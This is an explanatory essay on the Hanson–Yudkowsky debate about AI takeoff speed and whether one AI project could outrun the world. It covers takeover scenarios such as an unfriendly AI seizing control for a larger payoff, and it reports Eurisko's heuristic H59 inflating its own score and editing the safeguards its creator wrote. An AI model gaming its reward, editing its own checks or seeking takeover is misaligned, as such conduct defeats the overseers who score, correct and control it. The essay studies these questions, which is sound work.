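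Hanson objected that the fewer places can manufacture something, the harder it is to make it there unnoticed. He also pointed out that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve their quality, so the AI might not find the necessary skills written down.

The three-day turnaround limits how fast a takeoff could be. An AI that had to see one batch of proteins before designing the next could go through about ten batches in a month, though each batch could contain many variants. A takeoff within hours therefore could not include nanotechnology. A takeoff within a few weeks could include it only if the AI predicted how its proteins would behave accurately enough to succeed in a handful of attempts.

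### Sixty doublings

On 10 December 2008 Hanson guessed that the AI Yudkowsky was predicting would have to grow by "over twenty orders of magnitude", or sixty doublings, in roughly a week. Sixty doublings make only about eighteen orders of magnitude. Twenty orders take about 66 doublings, so the AI would have to double its capability about every two and a half hours. Hanson wrote that such growth was far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would estimate.

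He was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic output. The world has roughly 10^10 people, so an AI that can overpower all of them has to be about 10^10 times as capable as one person, and he assumed the AI would start far below one person.

Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected the AI to grow by two to six orders of magnitude between the end of the years of preparatory work and nanotechnology, and by some more afterwards.

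Two to six orders of magnitude is about 7 to 20 doublings. Over a week, that is one doubling every 25 hours at the low end and every eight hours at the high end. Over two years, it is one every 110 days or every 37 days. For a rough comparison, the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues report is about one doubling every 230 days, though efficiency isn't the same as Hanson's total capacity.

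Yudkowsky thought that much of the growth could come from correcting obvious human failings. People spend so little of their mental work on key scientific insights, and so much on red herrings, silly ideas and going to the bathroom, that he saw "at least three orders of magnitude speedup right there" on the thinking part of science. He gave no count to support this estimate, and Hanson's objection that a visible flaw can be hard to fix applies to it.

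The next day Yudkowsky conceded that a two-year FOOM would be enough, which removes most of the difficulties with timing. In two years an AI could wait for about 240 successive batches of proteins and for a factory to make new chips. But two years is only a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms, and a soft one by the usual definition. The remaining argument depends on whether one project could stay ahead of everybody else for that long.

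### What an AI would have to wait for

Häggström described a more general version of the manufacturing problem. Suppose 90% of research and development takes place inside the AI's mind, and repeated self-improvement keeps speeding up that part. The other 10%, which he called external logistics, will eventually take up nearly all the time, so even an infinitely fast AI would finish the work only ten times faster. He added that a better mind might find ways to speed up the logistics too.

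A hard takeoff would require an AI to greatly speed up everything its research has to wait for, including experiments, deliveries, construction and any decision a person has to make. To do ten years' worth of research in one week, it would have to fit all of these into that week, which is about 0.2% of the original time.

LessWrong's *AI takeoff* lists the need for real-world feedback as one possible reason for a soft takeoff, because events outside the computer happen at their own pace. An AI that redesigns itself also has to find out whether the new design is better. In *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010), Hanson compared minds with cities and wrote that starting over works only if the builders are sure which changes are good.

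Yudkowsky argued that a well-designed mind would need much less data than a person does. He also thought that people used their existing experimental results inefficiently, so an AI might discover a lot without new experiments. This is plausible for a field with a lot of unexplained data, but less convincing for a new way of designing minds, since there are no results yet from a design nobody has tried.

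More recent studies mostly concern an AI that improves its software on existing computers, without waiting for factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that ordinary software improvements could cause an intelligence explosion if they feed back into research, even without a sudden jump in capability. If so, a government that tracked only computer chips could miss most of the progress.

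Such an AI still needs computers to run its experiments, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) emphasizes how large those experiments must be. If small experiments are informative, more efficient software lets researchers run more of them on the same computers. But if researchers have to test every idea on a system as large as the best existing one, a fixed stock of computers limits the number of tests per year, and faster thinking can do little except choose better tests. In the 2026 model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research also has to wait for people as long as some research tasks still need them.

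The estimates that favour an explosion don't put it within hours either. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation. Ord expects the rounds of improvement to reach some minimum length. If that minimum were a month and each round doubled the AI's capability, Hanson's twenty orders of magnitude would take five and a half years. If each round brought a tenfold gain, the twenty orders would take twenty months, and the two to six orders that Yudkowsky expected before nanotechnology would take two to six months.

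## Why did Robin Hanson doubt that one project could outrun the world?

If a takeoff lasts two years, other people have time to copy what works, raise money and catch up, and Hanson expected them to do so. He thought the whole world economy might start doubling every week to every month, perhaps within a century. At one doubling a month, it would become about 4,000 times larger in a year. But he doubted that one project could grow like that by itself.

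Hanson's list of 18 November 2008 shows how much he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence could come from hand-written code or from emulations, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. Both also treated long historical trends as weak evidence about the future. Yudkowsky expected hand-coded AI to come before emulations, which Hanson called a modest disagreement. Their big disagreement was over whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly take over the world, which Hanson gave less than a 1% chance. His figure is low partly because the event is so specific. It excludes a takeover by an emulation project or by a hundred hand-coded AIs acting together.

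Hanson and Yudkowsky first clashed over this in June and resumed in earnest on 12 November. They disagreed about how to argue. Yudkowsky wanted to go through his premises in order, starting with the origin of life, to find the first one Hanson rejected. Hanson kept asking for the main argument, and once wrote a summary himself because Yudkowsky hadn't supplied one. When Yudkowsky posted an essay on nanotechnology on 27 November, Hanson hoped that he was "at long last" coming to the heart of his argument. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know what Hanson would consider the heart of it.

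### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened with a business plan for an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. The company would spend millions improving them, keep the best versions for its own toolmakers, and continue in private until its costs were so low that it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that people have always used tools to make other tools, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three such bursts in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

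Of the people Hanson knew of, Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, had come closest to trying UberTool's plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why, if UberTool's plan was unreasonable, it was reasonable to expect the same from a small team of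 AIs or a single AI.

Yudkowsky's first reaction was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He gave a better answer after reading part of Engelbart's 1962 paper. He argued that most of the thinking that goes into inventing a better computer happens in parts of the brain that a mouse doesn't affect. If Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of their work consisted of fighting the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. His team also got most of its progress from outside sources, such as chip-makers. If it produced only 1% of the advances it used, making the team 50% more productive would speed up its progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky wrote that it would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

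Hanson found it hard to believe that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive, the figure Yudkowsky had used. Yudkowsky explained that he was counting only gains that went toward making still better tools, and that most office work doesn't contribute to that.

Häggström wasn't sure that this settled the matter. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, he supposed that writing takes up 2% of research, compared with his 90% for the thinking inside an AI, and asked whether the two really differ in kind. They differ only in degree, but the difference is large. An infinitely good word processor would speed up research by only about 2%, while an infinitely fast AI would speed it up tenfold.

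Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson about Engelbart. He thought that even a determined attempt at the UberTool plan would have failed, because computers needed the work of thousands and then millions of engineers outside the company. He expected a different result only if the tool was itself a mind and could take over more and more of that outside work. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence against a small team with clever tools outrunning the world, but much weaker evidence about a system that could replace the engineers, since Engelbart had no such system.

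### Deep insights and small improvements

Yudkowsky thought that a small team of programmers might still suddenly pull far ahead if they had an insight into intelligence that others lacked, one as broad as calculus.

Hanson replied that insights vary enormously in scope, and guessed that they follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. Yudkowsky could accept that too, because the few largest insights may account for most of the progress in a field or for very little, depending on how steep the power law is.

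Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a mind's ability comes mainly from its architecture (its basic design) or its content (what it knows). After his self-modifying program Eurisko stalled, Douglas Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He believed a program has to know a great deal before it can learn much by itself. Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat was "wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson found Lenat's theory quite plausible and asked Yudkowsky to explain what was wrong with it. Yudkowsky answered by listing the titles of five of his older essays. One of them, "Artificial Addition", makes the same point as his story about researchers who store every sum as a separate fact.

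This matters for locality because, if ability is mostly content, an AI can't leap ahead by rewriting itself. It still has to collect the content, much of which will belong to other people. But if ability is mostly architecture, a few people with the right idea may need very little from anyone else. Hanson conceded on 30 November that architecture can affect how fast an AI grows, but he doubted that people would soon discover one that made such a large difference. He later explained this doubt by comparing minds with cities, where quality depends on getting a great many details right.

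### Four jumps in growth

Hanson's main evidence came from economic history. He saw long periods of steady growth, broken by perhaps four known jumps to a faster growth mode. These came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He wrote that the growth rate rose roughly a hundredfold with farming. He used the timing and size of these jumps to estimate that another was perhaps overdue, that it would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month.

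Yudkowsky objected that the pattern might not continue when its causes changed. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, depends on engineers who think at human speed. If minds that ran a million times faster took over their work, it would be strange to expect the same growth curve. Hanson himself gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as it had. Häggström was less convinced, because he thought the data set was too small and that Hanson said too little about the mechanism that would keep the series regular.

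The same history also shows who benefits. The first living things eliminated all trace of any rivals, and humans got so far ahead of other animals that the others never caught up. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads. Hanson's explanation was that information had come to spread more easily to rivals. A chimpanzee can't acquire a useful human gene, but a farmer can copy a neighbor and a manufacturer can hire away a competitor's staff.

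That explanation is plausible, but it leaves open whether AI would be more like a new industry or a new species. Yudkowsky argued that it would be more like a new species in a dialogue he posted on 23 November. A Believer and a Skeptic, who have never seen intelligence before, discuss what the first humans might achieve. The Skeptic is sure that chimpanzees will keep up because they share 95% of their genome with humans, and that humans will trade ideas with them anyway. The Believer answers that chimpanzees can't offer enough in return to justify the effort of explaining an idea to them. Häggström enjoyed the dialogue but had a nagging feeling that it resembled the way cranks defend themselves by pointing out that people laughed at Galileo too.

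Hanson accepted the point about chimpanzees and asked what would stop information from spreading in the same way next time. Yudkowsky replied that a human can't install an improved cortical algorithm, even if the AIs that use it are willing to trade. This is a good reason to think people could fall far behind AIs, but Hanson had asked about one AI getting ahead of the others. AIs that run on ordinary computers might copy each other's software quite easily.

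### What a head start is worth

On 30 November Hanson wrote that he found the speed hardest to believe. Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI that might double its ability in an hour, which was far shorter than the lead one team usually has over another or the time people need to react.

A calculation shows why this was so important to him. Suppose two projects grow at the same constant rate, but one starts earlier. The leader's advantage depends on how many doublings fit into its head start. If ability doubles every month, a one-day head start puts the leader about 2% ahead. If ability doubles every hour, that day contains 24 doublings, and the leader has about 17 million times the other project's ability.

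But doubling every month, a growth rate Hanson considered likely, can also produce an enormous lead. He thought the first successful emulation project might be up to about a year ahead of its closest competitor. With a full year's lead, a project that could sustain this rate by itself would have grown about 4,000-fold by the time the competitor began. Hanson therefore needs to show both that growth takes months instead of hours and that no project can grow at the new rate without the rest of the economy. Most of what he wrote about trade tries to establish the second point.

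### Trade, leaks and self-sufficiency

On 16 November Hanson listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be larger if early winners gain resources that help them win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller if firms buy parts from each other, share standards, own shares in each other or can't keep their methods secret. After Hanson reworded his introduction to the list, Yudkowsky agreed with all of it. He wanted to add "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor can use its output to improve itself, which he said was one of the factors he paid most attention to. Hanson wasn't sure he understood it, and didn't see why AIs would have a larger advantage of this sort than human teams that make tools.

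Hanson had argued for interdependence since at least 1999, when he wrote the essay "Dreams of Autarky". He thought futurists habitually imagine things that need nobody else, such as space colonies that make everything they use, or a factory in a single box. He pointed out that a colony in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to make self-sufficient than one in space, yet there is little interest in building those. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but so do groups that trade, and the trading groups remain far ahead.

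Yudkowsky used nanotechnology to describe how a group might become less dependent on outside suppliers. Engelbart's team had to buy chips from one company and electricity from another, and couldn't improve either. A machine that builds things from atoms could make its own solar cells and spare parts, so more of each improvement would stay inside the group. He didn't think this alone would let anyone take over. A factory might make 25% of its own parts at first, then 50%, then 90%, and many countries might progress together.

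He worried more about somebody adding emulated researchers. If they think ten thousand times as fast as people, a group that gets an improvement fifty minutes before its rivals has almost a year of thinking time to find the next one. He said that a group that has "swallowed" both its suppliers and its own research will compound its gains faster, which makes a race less stable even when everyone starts level.

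Hanson agreed that automation would probably increase step by step, but said this needn't make production local. Different groups might each automate a few kinds of production and ship their products to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that the typical computer does its own hard calculations, even though sending them to specialised machines elsewhere would cost very little. He admitted this proved nothing, and Hanson saw no way to know which pattern future factories would follow.

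Yudkowsky expected trade to be harder in AI than in either case. Projects designed their systems very differently, and even in the ordinary AI research of 2008 they shared hardly any of what the systems had learned. He also mentioned that several unfriendly AIs might trade improvements, stay level with one another, reach a compromise and then "do a synchronized takeoff", in which they consumed the biosphere. This scenario grants almost all of Hanson's position, because no AI outruns the others, although they all outrun people.

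By the end of November, Hanson and Yudkowsky were also arguing about whether a leading AI would want to trade. Yudkowsky imagined an unfriendly AI that already had a decisive advantage and would get a payoff of 10 for sharing its technology and trading, or 1,000 for taking over the universe. He expected it to take over. His invented payoffs illustrate what an AI might do with a decisive lead, but they aren't evidence that any AI will get one.

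Hanson called this kind of thinking "total tech war". He argued that people can treat any important new technology as a fight to the death, and that if enough of them do, they will have one. An AI project that announces a plan to take over the world could provoke a serious conflict even if the plan has no chance of working. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase, since he hadn't, as he put it, stabbed anyone in the throat. In his view it was the technology that decided whether a winner could take everything, whatever people felt about it, and he distinguished three situations:

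- Progress may be smooth enough that nobody can take over, even if nobody shares.
- It may be steep enough for one project to win through compound growth if everybody keeps secrets, though not if they share.
- It may contain cliffs, where a single discovery gives its owner the option of taking over regardless of how much everyone shared before.

Yudkowsky put nanotechnology in the middle of this range and AI among the cliffs. Hanson's warning applies best to the middle case, where people's expectations affect the result. When asked, Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he came to believe in the cliffs, but he was still waiting for an argument that they existed.

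### If emulations come first

Hanson thought that emulations would probably arrive before hand-coded AI because he accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that their own field had many decades to go. He took trends in the relevant technologies to suggest that emulation would need only two to six. On 22 November he described what he expected to happen:

1. Once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most of them fail within a decade.
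2. One group produces an emulation that is sane and cooperative but very expensive to run. The news attracts enormous investment to its competitors.
3. The leaders look for ways to make emulations cheaper. They find large savings at first, and then the savings get harder to find.
4. Somebody starts to sell emulations when they cost much less than the wages of some profession. This risks leaks, but the revenue is irresistible.
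5. The whole economy speeds up. The winners make trillions of dollars, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but no more than that.

Carl Shulman, who wrote two guest posts for the debate, thought that the leader would have a better option at the fourth step. When an emulation costs less than a human engineer, the project can put copies of its own best engineers to work on making emulations cheaper still. He described this with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the design. The hardware, h, is how much computing power the project has. The efficiency, e, is how many emulated researchers it can run on one unit of hardware, and it depends on s. Then

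ds/dt = h × e(s)

If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, progress is exponential, and a thousand times as much hardware makes it a thousand times as fast. The formula assumes that a thousand times as many researchers get a thousand times as much done, which is optimistic, since they will duplicate some of each other's work. Even so, Shulman had found a route to a local jump that requires a working emulation and a great many computers, but doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence.

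Hanson thought this rested on "a basic economic confusion". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and customers will pay $100 an hour. If the project keeps the engineer for its own research, it gives up the same $100 an hour that a competitor would pay to rent the engineer. The owner has more money than its competitors but no special advantage at research. James Miller, an economist who contributed a guest post, added that a competitor with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

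This argument holds as long as the engineers are for rent. Shulman replied that an owner with the only cheap emulations in the world might refuse to rent them out, because its monopoly would end once the design leaked. He also thought it absurd to suppose that a government would leave such a company alone. He expected the government to seize the technology and supply the computers itself. The project that might outrun the world would then be a state with an army, and some of Hanson's points about competitive markets would no longer apply to it.

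Hanson doubted that copies of one person would stay loyal to such a plan, and asked Shulman whether he had ever watched twins fight. Shulman suggested that a government could test copies exhaustively and regularly replace them with earlier saved versions. Hanson told him he sounded like Dr. Strangelove. Shulman said he wanted treaties with inspections and wasn't arguing that peace was impossible.

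In his other post, Shulman used Hanson's own scenario to argue against him. Millions of copies of a programmer called Alice specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another programmer, Bob, offer to do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so its owners are entitled to switch them off. If the Alices resist, the human owners may lose everything. If the owners can reliably make millions of people accept their own deaths, a government could use the same method to build an obedient workforce and take over the world.

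Hanson thought that many cultures had found ways to accept death. He suggested several milder precautions, such as hardware that owners can track and disable, or retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world. He wrote that lenders already repossess cars, and nobody expects a totalitarian world government to follow. Shulman asked for the chance that a secret government project with a six-month lead would gain control of the world, and Hanson replied without giving a number. Shulman said he would need several more posts to explain in detail how it could happen. He had shown that Hanson's scenario needs strong methods of control, but not that those methods would be enough to conquer the world.

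In his own post, Miller expected the first emulation to run on rented computers, at a cost of perhaps $300 million, and to take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Everybody would then know years in advance that cheap emulations were coming, which made a surprise less likely. It also made a race more likely, and he feared that the American and Chinese militaries would each take huge risks to get cheap emulations first, although both would prefer to go slowly.

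### Whose concepts to use

A dispute about method underlay most of these exchanges. Hanson preferred concepts that economists had developed to explain growth, because thousands of researchers had tested them on many cases over decades. He complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own, such as optimization power, that few others had adopted.

Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's concepts left out the most important thing. He wrote that to put human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". As an analogy, he said we could predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock either by observing that other people have died of it or by knowing what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. He wanted to reason about AI that way, since no AI had ever redesigned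 itself.

Hanson answered with a long list of ways to think about a hammer. Its weight and volume matter to someone who has to carry it, its length and conductivity matter in a thunderstorm, and its colour matters if it is going on a wall. He argued that none of these ways of thinking is deeper than the others, and that they differ only in how useful they are for a given purpose.

In June he had tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the optimization process itself have the largest effects, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, and writing and science should have caused the later jumps. Hanson found that the jumps caused by humans, farming and industry were of similar size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few farmers could write, and what people wrote didn't help farming much.

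Yudkowsky replied that growth was the wrong thing to measure. A wolf that is 20% better at hunting but needs 10% more food may replace the older kind and leave fewer wolves overall, even though natural selection has produced a better design. He added that evolution rarely improves its own workings, because any such change has to bring a benefit within a generation or two. These are reasonable points, but they make his theory very hard to test. Hanson asked why anyone should worry that such a change would speed up future growth if it had no clear connection with past growth.

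On 24 November, Yudkowsky wrote that economists seemed to leave the origin of new discoveries to other fields, and he invited readers to correct him. Hanson and another commenter pointed him to a literature on growth that comes from within the economy, including a 1998 paper by Martin Weitzman on how old ideas combine into new ones. Yudkowsky retracted the criticism and said he was reading the work they had suggested. So economists can describe a feedback loop, and the equation that Chan and colleagues later applied to AI research comes from this kind of economics. But it gives an explosion or a slowdown depending on the numbers put into it. Hanson could defend his use of economic concepts, but they did not by themselves establish his conclusion.

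### After 2008

In a comment on 26 November 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could go FOOM relative to human society. He and Hanson argued about the same themes in person at Jane Street Capital in 2011, and Hanson was still arguing against the basement scenario in 2013.

Their readers disagreed too. Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book, though he didn't know who was right. The economist Bryan Caplan sided with Hanson on locality in a post on Econlib (2013). He thought superintelligence, if it came, would arrive gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson took it seriously at all. Caplan observed that people with high IQs don't get smarter with age, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

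Caplan's observation about people is weak evidence about a seed AI, because nobody who studies intelligence can edit their own brain. He is probably right that self-improvement would level off eventually, but Yudkowsky could agree, since that might happen far above the human level. Caplan shared Hanson's expectation about locality, but neither point is evidence for or against it.

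## What happened when programs were set to improve themselves?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly from economics, biology and thought experiments, but by 2008 a few people had written programs that changed their own rules or code. Both cited Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford University. Lenat wanted it to overcome a problem with his earlier program, AM.

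### AM runs dry

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding and judging new concepts. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how AM got from sets to the natural numbers, then to addition and multiplication. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to examine extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

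After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce junk, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat suspected that heuristics he had written for sets didn't suit arithmetic. He added some new heuristics by hand, but the share rose only slightly.

Lenat later gave a deeper explanation in *EURISKO* (1983). AM stored each concept as a short test in the programming language Lisp. For example, its test for a "set of sets" checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got a test for a list of lists, which is also a reasonable concept. Small changes to short pieces of Lisp often make mathematical sense because the language has close ties to mathematics. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke". As AM built on its own discoveries, the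 tests grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful.

### Heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat's solution was to let the program discover heuristics as well as concepts. Eurisko stored each concept as a "unit" with labelled slots, including one called Worth that held a score from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics were units too, so one heuristic could examine, copy or alter another. Eurisko chose a topic, took the most promising task on that topic's list, applied the heuristics that seemed relevant, and recorded how long they took and what they produced.

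One of Eurisko's heuristics, H12, had often succeeded, and another was to generalise anything that had. H12 had a preliminary test for whether it might be relevant, which required several conditions to hold at once. Eurisko changed "and" to "or", so that any one condition was enough. The new version passed the preliminary test more often but was not relevant in any additional case, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake, and tried them out. One that survived prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

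This is recursive self-improvement on a tiny scale, since Eurisko had learned to change its own rules better, but only by avoiding one kind of bad edit.

Lenat took years to get even this far. In his first attempts, each heuristic had one large block of code for when to act and another for what to do. Some blocks were over a page long, and changing them almost always made the heuristic useless or worse. He gradually split the blocks among dozens of specialised slots, until the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. Changes then began to produce working heuristics again. Eurisko also needed a new kind of slot for about every seven heuristics it found. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown asked where the meaning of a machine's discoveries "really resides", and emphasised how much depends on how a program represents its ideas. On this view, some of the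 credit for AM's discoveries belongs to the people who designed Lisp.

In mathematics, Lenat started Eurisko with fifty heuristics that covered most of what AM's heuristics had done. In about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 that he agreed were interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful kinds of slot, but no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory.

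Lenat also let Eurisko work on its own code. Lisp has a quick test for whether two things are the same object and a slower one for whether they have the same contents. Eurisko identified the first as a special case of the second and began to substitute one for the other. Most of the substitutions were useless or introduced bugs, though a few were improvements. Eurisko also corrupted the basic data that its Lisp system depended on, and Lenat found it hard to prevent a recurrence. He described a large program as thousands of pieces in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", in which a random change will probably cause an error.

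Douglas Lenat had originally hoped that Eurisko would rewrite its control code, which decided what to work on next. This was the part of its self-improvement closest to a seed AI's, but he reported that it "always resulted in bugs".

Another problem was that Eurisko could change the way it kept score. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat found that whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, H59 added itself to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit any safeguard he wrote, so he finally put a small part of the program off limits to them. Eurisko also once produced a heuristic for removing all machine-written heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible, and that heuristic was among the first Eurisko deleted.

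### A trillion credits

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet, and the rules ran to more than a hundred pages. A ship had about fifty features with perhaps ten possible values each, so there were roughly 10^50 possible ships. The game's designers had analysed the problem by computer and concluded that a fleet of about twenty huge ships was best.

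Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game, along with a starting fleet much like the designers' favourite. Eurisko then altered the fleet at random, simulated a battle against the previous version, looked for differences between winner and loser, and turned them into rules for the next design. Each battle took two to thirty minutes. According to Johnson, Eurisko ran about 10,000 of them.

Eurisko's fleet for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and five of the opponent's 20. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. Eurisko also had a tiny defensive ship that almost nothing could hit. The idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round when the rest of its fleet had lost.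 Most opponents gave up early, and Eurisko won the tournament.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Many of Eurisko's old designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics still worked. One was that the best choice is usually near an extreme but not at it. Eurisko won again, with fast ships that had no armour. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he didn't enter again.

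Eurisko had regular help from Lenat, who checked the results every twelve hours or so, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong, and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. Because he kept removing bad heuristics by hand, we can't tell from the tournaments what Eurisko would have done without him.

Lenat also acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in a rulebook and hadn't learned much about naval warfare. For example, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so a ship with 370 people was left with 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

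Traveller was an ideal subject because a computer could simulate the whole game. Lenat listed such simulation as a condition for automated discovery, and pointed out that a program can't learn more from a simulator than the simulator's makers put in. A program using a simulator of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws, but it would never find Einstein's. A seed AI that tested its ideas only in simulation would have the same problem.

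### Why did Eurisko stall?

In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase recalled that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. Eurisko didn't lead to one either. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and that its self-improvement loop was more closed than those of natural selection or human culture. But he wrote in Hanson and Yudkowsky that it "ran out of steam".

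This didn't surprise him. Eurisko had not started with human-level intelligence, and it changed itself either blindly or by following simple rules. It lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options. In his nuclear comparison, k was below 1, because each improvement led on average to fewer than one further improvement. On this reading, Eurisko's failure shows that the ability to edit oneself is not enough for an intelligence explosion, but it leaves open what would happen if the editor were as good as a human programmer.

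One of Lenat's own experiments supports the point about insight. He had Eurisko simulate animals that competed and reproduced. The animals hardly improved with random mutations, but they improved quickly once Eurisko had rules about which changes belonged together, such as thicker fur with a thicker layer of fat.

By 1989, Lenat himself blamed a lack of knowledge. *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) argued that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so those who know little learn slowly. Lenat estimated that Eurisko knew about ten thousand things and a six-year-old child about a billion. His remedy was Cyc, a hand-entered store of knowledge that he had started in 1984. Asked when machines would learn, he joked that the answer might be "September 1, 1994." Cyc had half a million entries by 1989, and he expected it to have a hundred times as many by the end of 1994.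 He predicted that at about that point it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly by itself, partly by reading.

Hanson took the same lesson from Eurisko, and it added to his doubts that a new architecture could make one AI suddenly leap ahead. He thought anyone who admired Eurisko as much as Yudkowsky did should take its creator's conclusion seriously.

Yudkowsky denied that Cyc contained any knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI's memory with a random label and seeing what the AI could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, but he thought Cyc would be left with a few simple mathematical objects and nothing about the real world. Hanson replied that a person who had to speak and listen in random labels couldn't hold a conversation either, so the test doesn't distinguish real knowledge from fake. This is a fair objection, though a person who lost all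 their words would still have knowledge they could act on, such as how to get to the kitchen.

Cyc's history weakens Lenat's argument somewhat. In 2008, fourteen years after Lenat's target date, Hanson still thought that Cyc held only a small fraction of common-sense knowledge and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. But Cyc never collected enough knowledge to test what enough would do, and typing it in may have been the wrong way to get it.

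Lenat had given a different diagnosis in 1983, saying that finding a suitable representation was even more necessary than finding new heuristics. Nobody ran experiments that might have distinguished these explanations, such as giving Eurisko ten times as much knowledge in the same format. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because no one had followed up to study why it worked and why it stopped. He thought this fault was common in AI research. According to an abstract from the University of Edinburgh, very little later work built on AM. Eurisko is therefore good evidence that a self-modifying program can stall, but it shows little about what the program would have needed to keep going.

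### Compilers and proofs

An optimizing compiler that compiles itself gets faster only once, because it must preserve what a program does. The faster compiler produces the same output as the original, so compiling it again changes nothing.

Yudkowsky noticed an exception, which arises when the compiler normally runs out of time before finding every possible improvement. A faster version gets further before the deadline, so it may find more. He supposed that the first round makes the compiler 20% faster, and that the gain from each round is proportional to how much searching the compiler can do. The faster compiler then searches 1.2 times as much and produces a version 24% faster than the original. The next version is 24.8% faster. Each extra gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total never passes 25%.

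Under the same assumptions, a compiler that doubled its speed in the first round would be three times as fast as the original after the second, four times as fast after the third, and so on without limit. No real compiler could do this, because it would soon run out of ways to run the same calculation faster.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, proposed a much more ambitious design in 2003. His Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it proves that the change will help. It works like this:

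1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its surroundings, and the reward it is supposed to maximise.
2. It spends part of its time on its problems and the rest searching for proofs.
3. It looks for a proof that switching to some new piece of code now will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone and searching for something better.
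4. If it finds one, it makes the switch. The new code may replace the proof searcher too.

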